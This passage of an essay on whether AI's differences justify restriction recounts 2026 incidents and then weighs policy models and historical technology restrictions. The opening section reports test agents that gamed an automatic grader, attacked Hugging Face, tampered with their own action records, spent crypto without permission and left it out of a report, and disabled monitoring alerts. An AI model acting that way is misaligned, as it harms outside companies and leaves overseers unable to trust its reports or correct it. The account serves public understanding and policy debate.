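In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally ran an experiment of this kind. While testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

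It began when the test's makers unknowingly included some impossible tasks. Mostly, it was the agents given those tasks that started looking for a way to cheat. The same condition raised the rate of shortcuts most in *Instrumental Choices*. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them, so they spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool it.

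Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' reading is probably better because they had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, even allowing for doubts about how faithful such reasoning is. Under either reading, the agents were trying to get a passing score, as the boat in the lagoon was trying to get a high one, but they were skilled enough to harm an outside company.

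The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. Their common reasons were that the information would help everyone cheat and that they should help their peers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

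Some of the agents' behavior fits poorly with the usual picture of a machine that protects itself. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the outcome, and some ended their own runs in the process. This is consistent with instrumental convergence if the agents had come to treat the group's success as their goal, because survival would then be useful only as far as it helped the group. Or they may have been imitating human teamwork. Either way, anyone who had planned for each agent to protect its own score would have been surprised.

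The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though only in small trials. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because their target was the automatic grader. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about oversight, since people investigating an incident rely on the same kind of record.

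The investigators acknowledge several limits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, and they couldn't run further tests on the internal research model that caused most of the damage. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, explains that in some of that year's incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left them connected to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because its developers said the company was imaginary has followed its instructions, so the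 harm is mainly an accident that better instructions or a closed connection would have prevented.

Several of OpenAI's other cases are harder to explain that way. One of its research agents spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left this out of its report, as Ofonagoro describes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026). Others took over a German wiki forum, and OpenAI didn't disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*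 (2026).

People have also blamed AI for things it apparently didn't do. In November the American homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might have caused a series of computer failures at airlines, banks and Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

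### Human fault

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and didn't watch them properly. No court has tested these allegations. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. But OpenAI had already admitted that it failed to monitor the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says monitoring and controls were inadequate in every documented case.

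Human fault is compatible with the loss-of-control explanation, though many people treat the two as alternatives. An attack could be foreseeable only if the models had a known tendency to behave like this, and the complaint says that they often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. Similarly, a zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is seriously at fault because tigers are dangerous. Human error does weaken the claim that nobody could have prevented these incidents, since better isolation would probably have stopped most of them, at least with the models of 2026.

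### Getting control back

In every known case, people regained control. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, although OpenAI says the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. Nothing suggests that any agent established itself permanently beyond its developers' reach, so none of these events was a loss of control under the narrow definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that recovery be impossible or extremely costly. California uses the phrase more loosely when it says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents.

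Recovery was sometimes slow even without resistance from the AI. On 20 September an agent got around its restrictions during a training run. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before people intervened.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That would be close to a lasting escape. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Both people know the systems well, and the July agents' persistence gives their forecasts some support. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and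 most of their activity stopped when their runs ended. A system would need much more durable aims to keep control of the internet while everyone else tried to take it back.

### Caught before they were trusted?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will catch a badly behaved system while it is still doing unimportant work, and won't give it more important work. The incidents of 2026 allow a first test of this prediction.

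In some ways the prediction was right. The main incidents happened during tests or research, and the agents behaved so crudely that investigators could reconstruct much of what they had done. Nobody found a system that had behaved perfectly in testing and then turned on its owners after release. According to the prediction, a company should also hold back a system that misbehaves in testing. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done so, shelving the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

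The prediction was less accurate about timing. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and in late June a model gained administrator access to a system the agents shared. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's trials didn't work as a filter, because the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

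The July agents did not need anyone's trust to do serious harm either. They had no important job and no authority over anyone outside the test, but they reached another company's systems by using skills the test was meant to measure.

A developer may also trust AI systems long before releasing them to the public. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was already using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Of all the incidents, this comes closest to resistance to correction in real use, although being able to disable monitoring is different from doing so to avoid correction. It also counts most against the prediction, because OpenAI was already relying on these agents for work.

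## When a difference would justify restriction

By 2026 AI agents had done things no earlier machine could, such as breaking into an outside company to learn how a test worked. But a new risk may still be small, worth taking, or beyond any government's power to prevent. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because it is different has to explain why that difference calls for restriction.

In 2003 Bostrom called superintelligence different from past technologies, but he still wanted people to build it, carefully, as soon as possible. He thought that if it is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so delay only postpones the risk. He also wanted it to arrive before weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, because it could then protect people from them.

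Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology without its help. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both, and their chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 80%. This assumes that waiting wouldn't make superintelligence safer. If the extra time raised the chance of surviving it to 90%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, slightly better than 80%. If governments could prevent superintelligence permanently, people would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology, but they would also lose the benefits of superintelligence.

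### A gamble with everyone's life

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a global ban on developing superintelligence, but they aren't against technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they champion nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately expose volunteers to disease. They would let an inventor be reckless with customers who understood the dangers. They even think London was right to burn coal while industrialising, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer.

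They object to superintelligence because of the scope of the gamble. They distinguish risking your own life from risking your customers' lives, and both from risking the lives of bystanders or the whole species. They add that the odds are awful and the field is immature.

A disaster's scope matters for reasons beyond the number of deaths. After an ordinary disaster, survivors can help the injured, find out what went wrong and rebuild. Extinction would leave no survivors to do this, and people could not have opted out of the risk beforehand.

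But the scope of a possible harm can't settle the question without an estimate of its probability. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) points out that people cross streets even though doing so carries a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

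The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction from AI that they would accept, and calls it their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might prevent some of them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

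0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

The risks of successive models are probably not independent, but a sensible limit would still have to cover the whole course of development.

Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need the scope argument, because they think disaster is almost certain, and at those odds it would be wrong to risk even one town. The argument matters more to someone who puts the risk at 1%. Many patients accept a 1% risk of dying in an operation, but it doesn't follow that a company may impose the same risk on everyone.

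### Who has to justify what

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. He admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and largely agrees with them about jobs. But he thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. In his view, treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations".

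In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask what would make a regulation extraordinary. They name three marks:

- it acts on harms that people anticipate, not ones that have already happened;
- it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency powers.

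The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but consider it less justified when a milder measure could deal with the same risk. They also ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or control the movement of researchers between countries. This is a fair demand because a government that starts with a small restriction and finds it ineffective will be tempted to try a larger one.

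The three marks suit misuse better than loss of control. Restricting the developer puts the burden on somebody other than the culprit when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, but the developer is most directly responsible if the model attacks on its own initiative. A law that a legislature debates and passes doesn't bypass anything. So a statute that made developers show their most capable systems were under control before running them might have only the precautionary mark. Precaution is also hard to avoid when an escape would be permanent, since anyone who waited for a demonstration of the danger would be too late.

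Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that without a useful reference class of comparable cases, multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do gives no meaningful answer. The effects of policy are just as uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. Confining AI to a few companies, for example, might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They therefore favour policies that people with very different values could accept, and that would remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

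Restrictions on freedom tend to fail that last condition. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill were companies protecting their interests, but others thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they didn't share. This is a real drawback of restriction that a calculation of expected deaths leaves out.

However, a company that builds superintelligence also acts on a contested belief, that the system is safe enough, and exposes people who reasonably reject that belief to the consequences. A government that allows this doesn't directly restrict anyone's freedom, but it lets the company decide how much danger everyone else will live with. The principle is therefore much more persuasive against restricting a chatbot that gives legal advice, where courts can compensate the people it harms, than against restricting a system that might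 take control away from everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. That may actually help the case for a temporary restriction, since people could use the time to find out whether the risk is real before they go ahead.

### Waiting in order to learn

The precautionary principle is the usual name for acting before the evidence is complete. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions would forbid every option, including precautions and inaction, because every option carries some risk.

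In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting has value because it keeps the choice open.

Suppose a technology is 90% likely to be safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 in each period that people use it. If it is unsafe, adopting it causes a permanent loss of 100. Adopting it at once is worth

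0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

This is better than never adopting it, which is worth nothing. But suppose that one period of research would reveal whether the technology is safe. People could then adopt it in the second period only if it is, which is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10. Waiting is therefore better, even though immediate adoption passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

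The result depends on all of these assumptions. If people could withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, having lost only 10, immediate adoption would be worth 17 and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the research had less than an 89% chance of finding the answer, or if the pause had more than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to wait only if people are likely to learn something during the pause and then end it.

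People learn about the dangers of most technologies largely by using them, so a ban on all use would produce little information, and small, reversible trials would produce more. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can establish AI's risks well before deployment, which is one reason they dislike precaution. But small trials are less informative about a system that would behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. For such a system, the case for waiting depends on research into its internal workings or other ways to test it.

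Governments can also keep open the option of restricting AI later. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, warns that governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that act late may no longer be able to do much. It recommends that governments start building their capacity now. A government needs staff who can examine AI systems if it is to restrict dangerous ones later without also restricting many harmless ones.

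### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on the people who would die if superintelligence were delayed. He compares developing AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die from the operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing.

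His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

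(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

The high threshold comes from the assumption about ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the condition would be

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* < 33%

If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year, while people continue to die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. The delay that maximises life expectancy is then

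*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the logarithm isn't positive, launching immediately is best. The formula gives the following delays.

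| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it fairly slowly. A short delay is enough if research is very fast. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety improves little, so launching at once is better unless the risk is extreme.

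If AI starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then by this standard people should launch it when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The optimal delay is generally longer if people value later years less than earlier ones, or if they get less from their thousandth year than from their fiftieth. It is shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

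The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom would move quickly until somebody has built a system capable enough to launch, then pause, usually for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly instead of guessing what it will be like.

During the pause, developers could test the system and use the results to decide when to launch it. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its actual risk. Suppose developers think a system equally likely to have any of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. If it passes one test, their estimate should fall to about 20%, and if it passes a second, to about 12%. Even crude tests are therefore well worth waiting for. But the calculation depends on dangerous systems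 tending to fail. Häggström calls today's testing largely circular, because the results can be trusted only if the system is unable or not inclined to deceive its testers. A deceptive system might pass every time, and its developers would become more confident with each pass without good reason.

### What the life-expectancy sum leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but the choice almost determines the answer. He has estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths. Counting every possible future person as much as a living one, that delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 160 million.

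Few people would accept that conclusion either, and many philosophers deny that someone who never exists has lost anything. But living people can care about what happens after they die. Suppose that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that people value its survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives. The highest extinction risk at which launching is worthwhile then falls from 97% to 49%. If they value it ten times as much, it falls to 9%. So a fairly ordinary concern for posterity is enough to overturn Bostrom's conclusion, unless the risk is much lower than many of the people who worry about it believe.

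Bostrom considers concern for other living people and finds that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that this still excludes future generations, and that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

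The average also doesn't show who benefits. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 42 years, but almost nobody would call it an improvement. The model's usual case, in which everyone takes the same risk, is less unfair, but it assumes that whoever controls a superintelligence would share its medicine with everyone. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by a cruel government.

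Consent is another problem, because a patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas in Bostrom's analogy a few companies would operate on everyone. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver asks the passengers first. He concedes that giving each person on Earth a veto would stop almost any large project, so he asks for democratic approval instead. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population.

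A vote would be more legitimate than a decision by one company, but a healthy majority could still outvote people who are dying now and haven't consented to delay. No existing institution could hold such a vote, either. Even so, the two sides aren't in the same position, because a pause wouldn't cause the cancers that people die of while it lasts.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

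- it could come too early, so that people are less willing to pause when it would help;
- it could move the work to less careful developers, or into secret military programmes;
- chips and methods could improve in the meantime, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends;
- the power needed to enforce it could outlast it, or the pause could turn into a permanent ban.

He thinks a leading developer would avoid most of these problems if it paused to work on safety, using part of its lead. But leads are now only a few months, and competition makes such a pause harder.

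Häggström thinks Bostrom uses the disclaimers to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that companies will find convenient. That seems too harsh, since Bostrom states his assumptions openly and someone had to work out what follows from them. The paper shows that delay harms people, and that those who care mainly about people now alive can rationally accept some risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that a risk of 97%, or even 19%, is acceptable for a society.

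### Growth, extinction and gradual adoption

The economist Charles Jones reaches a more balanced result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which treats higher income as the main benefit of AI. In one of his examples, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it before shutting it off for good.

The answer depends on how quickly people tire of getting richer. Suppose first that a 10% rise in consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, say 0.1, however rich people are. On the same scale, a year of life at today's American living standards is worth about 6. Each year of AI adds 0.1 to that value and puts 1% of it at risk. Running the AI for longer is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10:

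6 + 0.1 × *T* = 10, so *T* = 40 years

By then, humanity would have faced a 33% chance of extinction, and if it survived, people would be about 55 times richer. If wellbeing levels off faster as people get richer, which many economists think is more realistic, a standard version of the same calculation gives only 4.5 years and a risk of about 4%. This is because people who are already rich would gain less from additional income than they would lose from extinction.

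Longer lives change this again, because extra years of life lose their value to people more slowly than extra income does. As Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So most of the disagreement between cautious and impatient economists could be about medicine. If narrow AI systems that nobody could lose control of were able to produce better drugs, there would be much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

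Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a less extreme choice, in which many industries can adopt a new technology at different speeds while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large, and a more productive technology would cause more harm if something went wrong, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

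Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology inefficiently, because they don't pay for all the damage it does to others. A single rule for every industry would help but generally wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors could work best together. Their conclusion is tentative and concerns how widely firms use a technology. Slower adoption by banks and hospitals wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own tests.

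Another option is to let firms go ahead but make them pay for any harm they cause. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that this kind of liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. For ordinary accidents, liability still seems the better default, because regulators don't have to predict which products will be dangerous. But it gives companies little reason to guard against extinction or a permanent loss of control, because no court could award damages afterwards.

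### What the verdict depends on

Whether AI's differences justify restricting a particular system depends on five quantities:

- the probability that building or running it leads to a catastrophe people can't reverse, added up over the whole course of development;
- how much a year of waiting would lower that probability, which depends on whether research and tests can reveal a system's real aims;
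- what the year would cost in deaths and lost income, allowing for whatever safer technology could provide instead;
- the probability that the restriction would work, meaning that the dangerous work wouldn't simply move elsewhere and that the restriction would end when it should;
- how much weight to give to future generations, and to people who never agreed to the risk.

A program that reads X-rays has a close to zero probability of causing an irreversible catastrophe, so these arguments give no reason to restrict it. For a system that could plan how to get around its overseers, reasonable people can put that probability anywhere from well under 1% to over 90%, and neither history nor theory can yet narrow the range much. The evidence on whether restrictions work is much better, because governments have long restricted dangerous technologies.

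## What happened when past technologies were restricted

Governments restricted many earlier technologies, and scientists sometimes held back before any government asked them to. But people who make the track-record argument often talk as if these technologies had developed freely. Some of the restrictions prevented serious harm and had few drawbacks. Others achieved almost nothing, and at least one probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

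### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on splicing in DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, biologists respected it.

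About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace a pause on some genetic engineering experiments with rules that were stricter for more dangerous work. Riskier experiments needed secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. Years of work then produced no known illness, and the agency began to relax the rules in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

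The restrictions on recombinant DNA research did little harm. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted bacteria to make human insulin had to fly to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment, and the experiment failed. A rival group working with the company Genentech succeeded that year using chemically synthesized DNA, which the rules didn't cover.

The biologists' pause is a good precedent for pausing to learn, because they did learn something and then ended it. It is a weaker precedent for restraint when the danger is real and the rewards are large. Few laboratories had the skills, most depended on the same public funders, and the biologists themselves were the first people at risk. They could also follow one another's work through publications, but nobody could monitor the Soviet army's work. During the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to make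 deadlier germs, although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspections.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the standard case of nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict a dangerous technology to a few holders. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) point out in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that diplomats started late. By the time six governments called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many countries didn't want to give up the option of building bombs. Governments took until 1963 to ban most nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970.

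Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so far below Kennedy's warning, since bombs are expensive and many countries that could build them rely on American protection instead.

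In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say nonproliferation was "at least somewhat enforceable" because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb makers usually raise that share to about 90%. This takes a large plant full of specialised equipment, which inspectors and spies can look for. (Some bombs use plutonium instead, but making it requires a reactor.)

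Kapoor and Narayanan also call the costs enormous, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even a restriction that mostly works can lead to war over a mistaken accusation. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq partly because it suspected the country had a nuclear programme, which had in fact ended years earlier.

### CFCs

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap, nonflammable, and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring.

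Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments tightened it as evidence and substitutes improved. Every country has since joined, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists who assessed the ozone layer for the United Nations in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

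The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, is probably the most successful restriction of a technology so far, and it had unusual advantages. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Members of the treaty refused to trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The main drawback was that many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

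### Encryption

The American government's attempt to control encryption went much worse. Officials treated strong encryption as a weapon because they feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to communicate in ways nobody could intercept. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying values on computers that were otherwise idle. A 128-bit key, which American customers could already use, has about 300 million billion billion (2⁸⁸) times as many possible values.

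The controls did little to keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. Foreign programmers could write their own, and protesters printed the code for one method on T-shirts. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for releasing an encryption program that spread abroad, but dropped the case in 1996. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the controls, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

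The policy was meant to protect Americans, but it was still weakening their security 15 years after the government dropped it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Gene-edited children

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations, so scientists feared that editing mistakes would spread through families. Many people also feared a market in designer children. A survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that by 2020 at least 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that no country expressly allowed it.

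The one well-documented breach came in 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The rules have apparently deterred most would-be imitators.

The rules against editing embryos also deny couples little, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If editing becomes safe enough to offer something that testing can't, pressure to relax the rules will grow much stronger. Several American start-ups were already planning research on embryo editing in 2025.

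### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best historical example of a technology whose restriction did more harm than good. People feared accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of weapons, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned many more against it. In 1978 Austrians voted not to switch on their country's newly built reactor. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, soon after Fukushima, and the last three in 2023. Much of the electricity that replaced nuclear power came from coal.

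The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by the number of deaths that fossil fuels cause for each unit. Their central figures were about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cost about

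8 × 29 ≈ 230 lives a year

With gas, the number would be about 24. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on how many people live downwind and what filters the power stations have.

Kharecha and Hansen measured the benefit of the reactors that people built, while the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha came closer to measuring the cost of restricting them, in Germany. They used hourly data to estimate what each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion a year. Their published 2022 version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but deaths from air pollution still accounted for most of it.

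In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl would eventually die of it. At 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's nuclear plant closures would pass that number in less than four years. Some estimates are several times higher, but even by those, the closures would have saved lives overall only if they had prevented a Chernobyl-scale accident every decade or two.

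Defenders of the nuclear closures can rightly say that coal caused the deaths, and that Germany would have done much less harm by shutting its coal plants first. But Germany didn't do that, and it makes little sense to judge a restriction by a substitute that people could have used but didn't.

### Technologies that people passed up

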